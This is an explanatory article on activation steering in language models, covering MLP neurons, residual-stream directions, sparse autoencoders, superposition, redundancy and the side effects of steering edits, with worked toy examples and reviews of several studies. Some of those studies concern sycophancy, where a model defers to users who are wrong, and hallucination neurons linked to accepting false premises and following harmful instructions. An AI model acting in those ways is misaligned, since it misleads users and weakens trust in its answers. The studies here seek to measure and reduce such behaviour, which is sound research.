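# Shared and redundant units in language models, and what they mean for targeted steering

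## What are units, concepts and steering?

Steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering some of the values it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. A researcher picks a point in the computation, shifts or overwrites a few of the values there, and lets the rest of the computation continue. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, demonstrated steering publicly. Its researchers had found a combination of neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at any mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased the strength of that combination, the model's answers began to centre on the bridge.

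Steering needs no retraining, but its precision depends on how the model stores concepts. A unit is any internal quantity that a researcher can read or change on its own. A concept is a property of the input or output that people can label, such as a news topic, grammatical number or tone. If each concept had its own unit, and each unit served only that concept, a steering edit would change only the behaviour it targeted. In trained models, one unit usually serves several concepts, one concept usually involves several units, and some of those units can substitute for others. How much this sharing and redundancy affects steering depends a good deal on which kind of unit the researcher edits.

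### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector at any depth is a running total of everything computed so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer $\ell$ does this:

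$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token, $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Because each layer only adds to the stream, a vector inserted at layer 10 becomes one more term in the sum and part of the input to every later layer.

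The MLP block has an inside of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give its standard form:

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the residual-stream vector into a much longer one. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry of that longer vector separately; in the original transformer it was the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Finally $W_2$ brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. An MLP neuron is one entry of the long vector just after $\sigma$. (Newer models such as Llama 3 multiply two long vectors together before applying $W_2$, and there a neuron is one entry of the product.)

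Each MLP neuron has a row of $W_1$, which determines what activates it, and a column of $W_2$, which determines what it adds to the residual stream. Raising neuron $i$'s activation by one therefore has the same effect as adding column $i$ of $W_2$ to the residual stream at that point. A residual-stream coordinate, by contrast, is one entry of $h$, the running total to which every block in the model can add.

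### Directions and dictionaries

A concept may correspond to a direction rather than a single coordinate. A direction is a fixed combination of many coordinates, treated as one unit. If $d$ is a direction of length one, the dot product $z = d \cdot h$ (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up) measures how strongly the direction is present in $h$. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, that some concepts do, and substantial evidence against the strong version, that all of them do.

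Researchers find directions in several ways. A popular method is to average a model's activations on texts that show some behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtract the average on texts that don't. Another is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier (often a logistic regression) that predicts a concept from the model's activations. The probe's weights form a vector, so they can serve as a direction.

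Both recipes need labelled examples of a concept chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs neither. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained on a small transformer, an encoder first computes a strength for each dictionary entry,

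$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

and a decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths,

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction belonging to entry $i$, a column of the decoder's weight matrix. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The penalty drives most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given input. Each $d_i$ must have length one, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty without making the $f_i$ sparser, by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate.

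Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They hoped the features would match single concepts better than neurons do, which later work has only partly confirmed. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder determines what turning it up adds to the model. Their weights are separate and need not agree, which matters for steering. It also matters that the reconstruction leaves a remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, that no feature accounts for.

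### Adding, clamping and zeroing

The commonest steering edit adds a multiple of a direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. Addition gives the same push at every token, whatever was there before. Clamping instead sets the unit to a chosen value $c$. For an MLP neuron that means overwriting one number. For a direction of length one with current strength $z$, it means

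$$h' = h + (c - z)\,d$$

so that the size of the push depends on the input. Zeroing is clamping with $c = 0$, which removes whatever was present along $d$. Suppose a direction has strength 2 at one token and 0 at the next. Adding with $\alpha = 5$ gives 7 and 5, clamping to 5 gives 5 and 5, and zeroing gives 0 and 0. SAE features take the same formula, with $f_i(x)$ in place of $z$ and $d_i$ in place of $d$, although running the encoder again on the edited vector won't necessarily return the value that the researcher set.

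Ablation replaces a unit's activation with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a different input, so that researchers can see what depends on the unit. A steering edit can use the same arithmetic, but researchers use it to change the model's behaviour rather than to learn about the unit. An off-target effect is a change in any behaviour or concept other than the one the edit was meant to change.

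### Departures from one unit per concept

The mismatch between units and concepts is an old theme. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) wrote that the most straightforward way for a network to represent a set of things is to give each thing its own computing element, which they called a local representation. They argued instead for distributed representation, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element takes part in representing many things. Distinguishing these two properties is useful for steering. Neither one implies a third property, redundancy.

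The table shows an invented model with six units and five concepts. Each entry gives the share of a concept's effect on the output that a given unit can supply.

| | French text | Sport | Legal language | Plural subject | Polite tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | all | | | | |
| Unit 2 | | all | all | | |
| Unit 3 | | | | half | |
| Unit 4 | | | | half | |
| Unit 5 | | | | | all |
| Unit 6 | | | | | all |

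Unit 1 is the ideal case. Unit 2 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to or affects several seemingly unrelated concepts. The plural subject is distributed, with units 3 and 4 each carrying part of it. Units 5 and 6 are redundant for polite tone, because either can replace the other and losing one changes little.

Polysemanticity appears along a row of the table, while the other two properties appear down a column. Ablation can distinguish a distributed concept from a redundant one, but watching the model run can't, because in both cases two units become active whenever the concept appears. Removing unit 3 halves the plural signal, whereas removing unit 5 has no visible effect unless unit 6 is removed too. Real models combine these properties, and a single neuron can carry several concepts while being one of many neurons that carry each.

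Polysemantic units became a practical problem when researchers began examining vision models neuron by neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether a subtle common feature explained this, they generated images that strongly activated the neuron. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no shared feature. Language models have such neurons too. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

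The definition of polysemantic includes the word "seem" because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a network may use concepts that people have no words for. A few units that look like jumbles may therefore each respond to a single concept nobody has named. The survey also defines polysemanticity more strictly than Olah and colleagues did. They called a neuron polysemantic if it responded to several unrelated inputs, while the survey also requires that changing the neuron should change behaviour connected with each concept. The stricter definition bears directly on steering, because a neuron that responds to Korean text may have no influence on what the model does with that text.

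### Polysemanticity without superposition

The leading explanation for why training produces neurons like these is superposition, in which a network packs more concepts into a space than the space has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in very small networks trained to compress a list of artificial features into a shorter vector and then recover the list, with a ReLU at the end. One version had five features of differing importance and only two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network began to store extra features in overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU never stored extra features this way.

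The overlap is tolerable because the features are rare. Two features that seldom occur together seldom interfere, and the ReLU can cut off the small false readings that remain. The overlap is also unavoidable. For example, three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other. If they are 120 degrees apart, each pair has a dot product of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, so a strength of 1 along one gives a reading of $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ along each of the other two.

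It is easy to slide from "this neuron is polysemantic" to "this model uses superposition", and the inference fails. Take two coordinates and two concepts, with directions

$$a = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1), \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, -1)$$

Both coordinates take part in both concepts. If the coordinates are neurons, then every neuron is polysemantic and every concept is distributed. Yet $a \cdot b = 0$, so the concepts don't overlap, and adding any amount of $a$ leaves the reading along $b$ unchanged. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each concept its own axis. Elhage and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that a code can involve every neuron in every input and still hold no more features than it has dimensions. In this case, steering can edit one concept's direction without changing the other concept, even though no neuron belongs to a single concept. Steering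 is quite different when there are more concepts than dimensions, because no rotation then gives every concept its own axis.

Bricken and colleagues give another reason neurons can become polysemantic, which doesn't require a rotation. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires only in A, the model is certain of the next word in A but has to guess among three words otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. The team uses this calculation to explain why forcing activations to be extremely sparse didn't get rid of polysemanticity.

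Superposition in large language models therefore remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Polysemantic neurons don't establish it, and neither does a successful SAE, because dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

### Two things called neurons

There is a reason to expect concepts to line up with coordinates in the case of MLP neurons. The function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, so the choice of axes changes the computation. For example, a ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we rotate the input counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply the ReLU, and then rotate back, we get $(1, -1)$ instead. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Training somewhat favors putting useful concepts on these axes, but many concepts still end up off them.

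The residual stream has no such function acting on it. Every block takes its input from the stream through one matrix and adds its output through another. One could rotate the whole stream, apply the matching rotation to all those matrices, and get a model that computes the same thing in different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a 200-million-parameter model whose normalisation step they had replaced with one that treats all directions alike, and the loss barely changed.

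Residual-stream coordinates should therefore be arbitrary, and in practice they almost are, except for a small group of outliers. In a typical layer of the same model, between 20 and 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values at some point, which shouldn't happen if the axes are arbitrary. The three researchers ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales its updates one coordinate at a time, but they did not prove it. Models they trained with random rotations built in performed just as well, so the outliers seem to be a by-product of training that the model doesn't need.

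Researchers use the word "neuron" for different things. In the toy-models work, Elhage and colleagues reserve it for coordinates in a privileged basis. Others apply it to any coordinate of any vector in the model, including the residual stream and the MLP output $m$, which comes after $W_2$ and has no privileged basis either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of units matters. They took sentences such as "The parents…", where Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "are" to "is", and looked for the smallest set of units that preserves this preference when every other unit is set to its average value. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of MLP output coordinates. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference.

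Earlier studies that compared SAE features with "neurons" used the MLP output as their baseline. Neurons' reputation as poor units therefore comes partly from measurements on coordinates that had little reason to be meaningful, and two papers may reach different conclusions about neurons simply because they measured different vectors.

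## Why would shared units make a steering edit miss its target?

A claim of targeted steering needs evidence that the edit changes the target behaviour and that it changes little else. One measurement can show the first, but showing the second requires measuring everything else the model does, and the evidence for it is often weaker.

The boldest claims involve a single unit. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) raised the activation of one neuron in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and a chatbot character became more distant. Three language models rated this change as stronger than the effect of changing random neurons. The comparison shows that the choice of neuron mattered, but not that the neuron does nothing else. Chawla and Dhiman note that many published single-neuron methods have proved fragile or nonspecific.

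### What two studies measured outside their targets

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy (deferring to users even when they are wrong) in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They trained a probe to recognise sycophantic answers from SAE features, then used the SAE's decoder to turn the probe's weights into a score for each neuron. They retrained only the top-scoring neurons, about 3% of the total, and froze everything else. Retraining changes weights, so this isn't strictly steering, but it rests on the same claim of precision. In the 2025 workshop abstract, they wrote that the method "avoids distributional shift", meaning broad unwanted changes in what the model outputs. They left that phrase out of the 2026 abstract.

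All the behavioural tests they report are tests of sycophancy. Three of them measure how often the model prefers a sycophantic answer to a neutral one:

| Topic of the questions | 2B model, before | 2B model, after | 9B model, before | 9B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

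O'Brien and colleagues list politics among the improvements, but under their scoring rule a higher percentage means more sycophancy. The edit therefore made both models less sycophantic on two topics and more sycophantic on politics. The smaller model's scores near 50% are also hard to interpret, because a model choosing at random would score about 50% too. The training penalized drifting from the original model's outputs, but without a test of general knowledge or reasoning, nobody can tell how well the penalty worked. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that training so few neurons can easily go too far and cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities.

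Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, examined more effects outside their target. They gave models multiple-choice questions that included the option "I am not sure". Llama 3 8B chose that option 44.8% of the time when prompted as a non-expert and 6.9% of the time when prompted as an expert. The team averaged the difference between the model's hidden states under the two prompts, kept the 0.5% of entries that differed most in each layer, and added four times that sparse vector to the middle layers at the last token of the prompt. With this edit, the model prompted as a non-expert abstained only 3.7% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 63.2%, about the same as under the expert prompt. Editing random entries instead barely changed either number.

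They then applied the same edit with no role in the prompt. The side effects were modest and differed between models. Llama 3's scores on five reasoning benchmarks moved by less than two points. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its accuracy fell from 51.0% to 46.0% by one scoring method and from 59.9% to 56.6% by another. On FACTOR, another test of factual accuracy, it fell from 71.6% to 68.3%. Mistral 7B lost five points on FACTOR, while Qwen3 8B gained one.

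Both teams call their units neurons, but neither edits MLP neurons as defined earlier. Huang and colleagues select about 20 of the 4,096 residual-stream coordinates in each layer. O'Brien and colleagues compute a score for each coordinate of the vector entering the MLP block. Each such coordinate probably carries part of many concepts.

According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a fair test of steering must measure the target response at several strengths, the effect on behaviours that should stay the same, and any loss of general ability. By that standard, the sycophancy study supports only a claim about its target. The study of role-sensitive neurons supports a claim that side effects are limited, except for a known effect on factual accuracy.

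### From overlap to side effects

Why expect side effects at all? *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives the usual argument in one step: features share dimensions, so "modifying one inevitably perturbs others". Spelled out for an edit that targets concept A, the argument needs four premises:

1. The unit serves both A and another concept, B.
2. The edit acts on inputs where B matters.
3. Later layers read the change as a change in B.
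4. Nothing after that restores B.

If all four are true, B changes. If any one is false, B may stay as it was, so "inevitably" is too strong.

The three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier discussion of superposition make this concrete:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

Suppose a later layer reads concept 2 by computing $d_2 \cdot h$ and passing the result through a ReLU. Adding $\alpha d_1$ to $h$ changes that dot product by $\alpha\,(d_1 \cdot d_2) = -0.5\alpha$ for every input.

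| Input | Edit | $d_2 \cdot h$ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8\,d_2$ | add $2d_1$ | 0.8 → −0.2 | 0.8 → 0 |
| $(0, 0)$ | add $2d_1$ | 0 → −1 | 0 → 0 |
| $(0, 0)$ | add $-2d_1$ | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| $d_2$ | set neuron 1 to zero | 1 → 0.75 | 1 → 0.75 |

Adding $2d_1$ always lowers the dot product by 1. This erases concept 2 on inputs where it was present at 0.8, but the ReLU removes the change on inputs where it was absent. A researcher who tested only inputs without concept 2 would therefore report no side effect.

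Steering in the opposite direction is worse, because adding $-2d_1$ to an empty input creates a reading of 1 for both concept 2 and concept 3, though neither is present. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes positive dot products between directions as the harmful kind, because they are more likely to produce false readings. Negative dot products are safer while strengths stay positive, as they do in the toy models, but steering with a negative $\alpha$ removes that safety.

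The last row shows the effect of zeroing a coordinate, neuron 1. On an input that contains only concept 2, this reduces concept 2's reading by a quarter, even though neuron 1 lies exactly along $d_1$ and so looks like a dedicated neuron for concept 1.

### Where the argument can fail

Whether a unit serves both concepts depends on what the researcher edits. In the earlier rotated example, zeroing a coordinate changes both concepts, while adding one concept's direction changes only that concept.

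The edit may also never coincide with B. Interference is normally low because features are rarely present together, but adding A's direction at every token removes that protection by making A present alongside everything else. A conditional edit, which acts only when the unit's activation lies in a chosen range, can restore some of that protection. It can't help when A and B normally occur together. For example, sycophantic replies are usually polite, so an edit that acts only on sycophantic replies will still act mostly on polite ones.

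A small enough change may have little effect on later layers. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual-stream vector at an early layer by larger and larger angles and measured how far the vector near the end of the model moved. Small rotations had little effect, but the effect rose beyond some angle. The models were more sensitive to rotations toward a single concept, such as wealth or gender, than toward a mixture of two. The difference is slight. With their typical fitted exponent of 2.3, a rotation toward an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5% larger to have the same effect.

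This gives some protection against spillover, because the part of an edit that lands on B may be small enough to stay below the threshold while the part along A crosses it. But a steering vector has to be strong enough to leave the flat region, and in these experiments edits along concept directions left it more easily than edits along random ones. The experiments also used five-token prompts and measured overall movement, so they don't show where the threshold lies for any particular behaviour.

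Finally, the model may undo the change. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the trace of an injected vector shrinks exponentially over later layers. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to push Llama 3.3 70B off topic. 3.8% of the time, the model interrupted itself with a remark like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still on. These results give little support to a claim that an edit is targeted, because the effect being undone was the intended one. To support that claim, later layers would have to restore B while leaving the change to A in place.

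### Are shared neurons inevitable?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LANCET*, argue that sharing is a mathematical necessity. They consider two losses, or measures of error. One concerns factuality (whether an answer is true of the world) and the other faithfulness (whether it is consistent with the text the model received). Let $g_{\text{fact}}$ and $g_{\text{faith}}$ be the gradients of these losses, so that entry $i$ of each vector is the rate at which that loss grows as neuron $i$'s activation rises. The argument assumes that the two gradients are not perpendicular on average. Now suppose that every neuron mattered to at most one of the losses. Then $g_{\text{fact},i}\, g_{\text{faith},i} = 0$ for every $i$, and so

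$$g_{\text{fact}} \cdot g_{\text{faith}} = \sum_i g_{\text{fact},i}\, g_{\text{faith},i} = 0$$

which contradicts the assumption. Some neuron $k$ must therefore affect both losses, and changing its activation by $\Delta h_k$ changes the faithfulness loss by roughly $g_{\text{faith},k}\,\Delta h_k$, which isn't zero.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion is much weaker than it sounds. A dot product doesn't depend on which perpendicular axes one uses, so the same proof shows that the two gradients share a coordinate on every set of perpendicular axes, including random ones. The result is therefore not specific to neurons. It also doesn't show that the shared neurons are polysemantic, because a polysemantic neuron serves concepts that seem unrelated, whereas factuality and faithfulness are closely related. Finally, the proof shows only that the shared effects are not zero, so they could be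 far too small to notice.

The proof also leaves open whether the side effect is harmful. Take two neurons, with

$$g_{\text{fact}} = (1,\ 0.5), \qquad g_{\text{faith}} = (0.5,\ 1)$$

Both neurons affect both losses. Changing the activations by $-0.1\,g_{\text{fact}}$ lowers the factuality loss by 0.125 and the faithfulness loss by 0.1. Changing them by $(-0.2,\ 0.1)$ lowers the factuality loss by 0.15 and leaves the faithfulness loss unchanged, because the two neurons' effects on the faithfulness loss cancel. These figures ignore curvature, which matters for large edits. Editing several shared neurons together can therefore avoid the side effect that editing only one of them would have.

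The experiments in the same paper are also evidence against the trade-off being inevitable. Wang and colleagues' method, LANCET, switches off neurons that matter more when the model hallucinates, except those that matter for general reasoning, and weakens nearby neurons by smaller amounts. On a Llama 2 chat model, it raised a TruthfulQA score from 57.6 to 67.8 and a faithfulness score from 17.4 to 27.6. TruthX, an earlier method, raised the first score to 63.6 but cut the second to 5.8. One reason for caution is that the team used the same benchmark, PDTB, to decide which neurons to spare and to measure faithfulness.

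Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, take sharing for granted and treat it as a cost. Their method multiplies the activation of every MLP neuron $j$ by

$$1 + c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j + \lambda}$$

where $g_j$ estimates how much scaling the neuron up promotes the wanted behaviour, $F_j$ estimates how much scaling it disturbs the model's predictions on general text, $c$ sets the overall strength and $\lambda$ is a constant that prevents division by tiny numbers. The method also caps how far each multiplier can move from 1. A neuron that helps a lot and disturbs little gets a large change. On Qwen3-4B the edit cut the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 15.5% to 1.75%, and average performance on three capability benchmarks fell by 1.1 points. The formula prices each neuron separately, so it can't exploit the kind of cancellation in the two-neuron example.

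The best current form of the supporters' claim is probably that side effects can be small even when every neuron is shared. The sharing argument alone can't refute this. But an average over three benchmarks can still hide a change in something that none of them tests.

### When other units carry the concept too

Editing a unit that several concepts share can change concepts other than the target. The edit can also have too little effect on the target if the concept is encoded redundantly, because units that weren't edited may still carry it.

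Suppose three neurons each have value 1, and the model produces some output whenever their sum exceeds 1.5. Removing any one neuron lowers the sum from 3 to 2, so the model still produces the output, but removing any two lowers it to 1 and the output stops. A researcher who tests the neurons one at a time will conclude that none of them matters. Another who removes neurons 1 and 2 together may conclude that these two control the behaviour, even though removing neurons 2 and 3 would have had the same effect.

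Clamping neuron 1 to −1 also flips the output, by lowering the sum to 1, but it leaves neurons 2 and 3 at full strength. The behaviour is gone but most of the concept remains, and a later layer that reads only neuron 3 will respond as before. Redundancy also makes overlap worse, because removing the concept completely means editing all three neurons, and each of them may serve other concepts.

There is some reason to think this could happen in real models. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from MLP neurons whether a model was giving a false answer. They used a penalty that drove most of the probe's weights to zero, usually leaving fewer than 0.1% of the neurons. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, such a penalty tends to keep one of them arbitrarily. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026)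 found signs of this in Gemma 3 4B. Of 22 selections across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with a neuron the probe had not selected. When they used a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons instead, at most a quarter of the original selections stayed near the top.

Correlated neurons aren't necessarily interchangeable, since they may have different effects on later layers. The decisive experiment would be to intervene on the correlated neurons, which Cavus and colleagues left for future work. When they switched off the nine neurons from one trivia set, the effect was small. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when they switched off random neurons from the same layers. The fall is also odd, because switching off neurons that supposedly promote hallucination should raise accuracy.

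The sycophancy study allows a more direct comparison, because O'Brien and colleagues also scored neurons with a probe on raw activations instead of SAE features. The top-ranked neurons were very different, but retraining them worked about as well. In the 9B model, sycophantic choices fell to 79.9% on language-processing questions, compared with 83.4% using the SAE-based list, and to 69.6% on philosophy questions, compared with 60.8%. Huang and colleagues likewise got nearly the same drop in abstention when they chose coordinates by a statistical test of consistency instead of by size, although their two lists may overlap. Sycophancy can also be detected outside the MLP blocks. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), probes on a Gemma 3 model detect it with 99.6% accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3% in the MLP activations, and also detect it in a small subset of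 attention heads.

Steering directions have the same problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that for small edits the change in a model's output is approximately $\alpha J v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $J$ is a matrix of sensitivities. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some other vector $v_0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

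and the output can't reveal which of the two vectors the researcher added. They also extracted steering vectors for five traits in two different ways. Some pairs were almost perpendicular, and one pointed in largely opposite directions, yet the steered texts scored about the same. That last result is less impressive than it looks, because two vectors that both had little effect would also score about the same.

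*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives a cleaner example, in a model where researchers had already located 16 directions that stored an intermediate result. Overwriting the result in those directions produced the intended next step 80% of the time, and an ordinary steering vector did so 64% of the time on new examples. At most 13.4% of the steering vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions, so it mostly reached the answer by another route. Someone who looked only at the outputs could mistake it for a weaker version of the same edit.

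### Behaviours that move together anyway

Even if every careful test of a steering edit found side effects, that wouldn't show that unrelated concepts share units, because the side effects could occur between behaviours that are linked in meaning.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found directions for 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, in the vectors that models look up for each token. They pushed a word along one direction and asked the model to place it on the other scales. Pushing "winter" toward beautiful also made the model rate it as kinder. As the overlap argument predicts, the side effects were proportional to the cosine similarity of the two directions (their dot product once both have length one). But people's ratings of the same words are correlated in much the same way. When Kozlowski and colleagues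 tried a transformation that reduces the overlap, the match with human ratings fell by about 20%, so some of the overlap is evidently part of what the words mean to people.

Superposition thus explains only one of two kinds of overlap. *Spectral Superposition* distinguishes incidental interference from interference that reflects real structure in the data. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that networks can arrange concepts that often occur together so that their overlap strengthens the correct reading instead of corrupting it. Similarly, *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) finds that the sets of neurons that steer two behaviours overlap more when the behaviours are more closely related. Gao and colleagues found that amplifying their hallucination neurons also tended to make models accept false premises, give in to mistaken criticism and follow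 harmful instructions. These neurons could be described as polysemantic or, as Gao and colleagues propose, as carrying one general tendency, over-compliance, of which hallucination is one form. Their data fit both descriptions, because they chose all four tests for involving compliance.

Changing one behaviour can also cause another to change. A model that abstains less will give more wrong answers, even if no unit serves both confidence and knowledge. When Huang and colleagues steered the "non-expert" towards confidence, 19.8% of all questions went from abstention to a correct answer, 13.2% from abstention to a wrong answer, and only 1.8% from a correct answer to a wrong one. Most of the new errors therefore came from answering more questions.

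To separate these explanations, one can change the target behaviour by other means and check whether the side effect still appears. The expert prompt edits no units, yet it lowered Llama 3's accuracy on the questions it answered from 69.3% to 67.2%. Steering lowered it to 65.5%, but steering also left fewer questions unanswered, so the extra drop may not come from the edited coordinates. In the sycophancy study, the two lists of neurons were very different, yet political sycophancy rose in both models with both lists. It did not rise appreciably in either model under the study's two rival methods, which used other training data. The training data is therefore the likely cause, in which case a better choice of neurons would not have prevented the rise.

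## How many concepts does one neuron respond to?

Published estimates range from about one concept per neuron to more than five. Much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers define a neuron, a response and a concept, so the totals mean little unless the reader knows the methods used.

### Coordinates that are large for two classes

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) studied how models process texts that people had sorted into classes. They used five datasets: IMDB and SST2 (film reviews, positive or negative), a set of short messages labelled by emotion, AG-News (news stories labelled world, sport, business, or science and technology), and DBPedia-14 (encyclopedia entries in 14 categories). Three of the four models, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, had extra training for the classification tasks. The fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, was instead given a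 few examples in its prompt.

The researchers use "neuron" to mean a residual-stream coordinate, not an MLP neuron. For each class, they ranked the coordinates by average absolute activation on that class's texts and called the top 30% salient. They counted a coordinate as polysemantic if it was salient for more than one class.

In GPT-2, the salient coordinates for positive and negative IMDB reviews overlapped by more than 60%. If 30% of the coordinates were chosen at random for each class, about 30% of those chosen for one class would also be chosen for the other, so the observed overlap is roughly twice the chance level. If overlap means the shared fraction of all coordinates chosen for either class, the chance level is only 18%. Haider and colleagues interpret the overlap as a high degree of polysemanticity.

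The overlap between the lists of largest coordinates for positive and negative reviews is weaker evidence of sharing than a comparison with random picks suggests, because some coordinates are large on nearly all text. A coordinate that averages 10 on both positive and negative reviews appears on both lists but carries no information about sentiment. A better baseline is the overlap between two random halves of the positive reviews, which would probably produce almost identical lists. Compared with that, an overlap of about 60% suggests that the two classes differ a good deal.

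Using the absolute value adds another problem, because a coordinate with a value of +5 on positive reviews and −5 on negative ones also appears on both lists, even though it is a clean sentiment unit. Positive and negative sentiment are also two ends of one scale, so they are hardly unrelated concepts. The news and encyclopedia classes are better test cases.

### A range for each concept

In the same paper, Haider and colleagues plotted a salient coordinate's activations separately for each class. The activations for each class formed a bell curve, and the curves often had different centres. For example, a coordinate's activations might centre on one value for sport and another for business. The researchers propose attributing a concept to a range of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron, and call the method NeuronLens.

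Several statistics support the bell shape. In Llama, for example, the average skewness is close to 0 on every dataset, and over 90% of coordinates stay within a 10% deviation from a normal distribution. But none of these statistics shows that the classes' curves are separated, because two classes with identical bell curves would pass every test.

For separation one has to look at their comparison of pairs of classes:

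| Model and dataset | Pairs that overlap by less than 25% | Pairs that overlap by more than 75% |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | 52% | 13% |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 23% | 24% |
| Llama, AG-News | 18% | 28% |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 27% | 24% |
| Llama, Emotions | 4% | 42% |

The abstract describes the overlap as minimal, which fits BERT much better than Llama, the only one of these models not trained on the classes. The pattern also varies among polysemantic coordinates within the same model. In GPT-2, coordinate 480 has partly separate curves for the four news classes, while the four curves for coordinate 675 lie on top of one another. The classes overlap heavily in GPT-2's early layers, and distinct curves begin to form only around layers 5 and 6 of 12.

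To find the range of a concept, NeuronLens takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the coordinate's activations on texts of that class:

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

If the class's activations follow a perfect bell curve, this range contains about 99% of them. The edit sets the coordinate to zero if its current value lies in the range, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

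Editing a range that wide avoids affecting another concept only if the two concepts' centres are far apart. Suppose the activations for concepts A and B form bell curves of equal width on some coordinate. The table shows the share of B's activations that an edit aimed at A would still affect.

| Distance between the centres | Area the two curves share | B's activations inside A's range |
|---|---|---|
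| 1 standard deviation | 62% | 93% |
| 2 | 32% | 69% |
| 3 | 13% | 31% |
| 4 | 5% | 7% |

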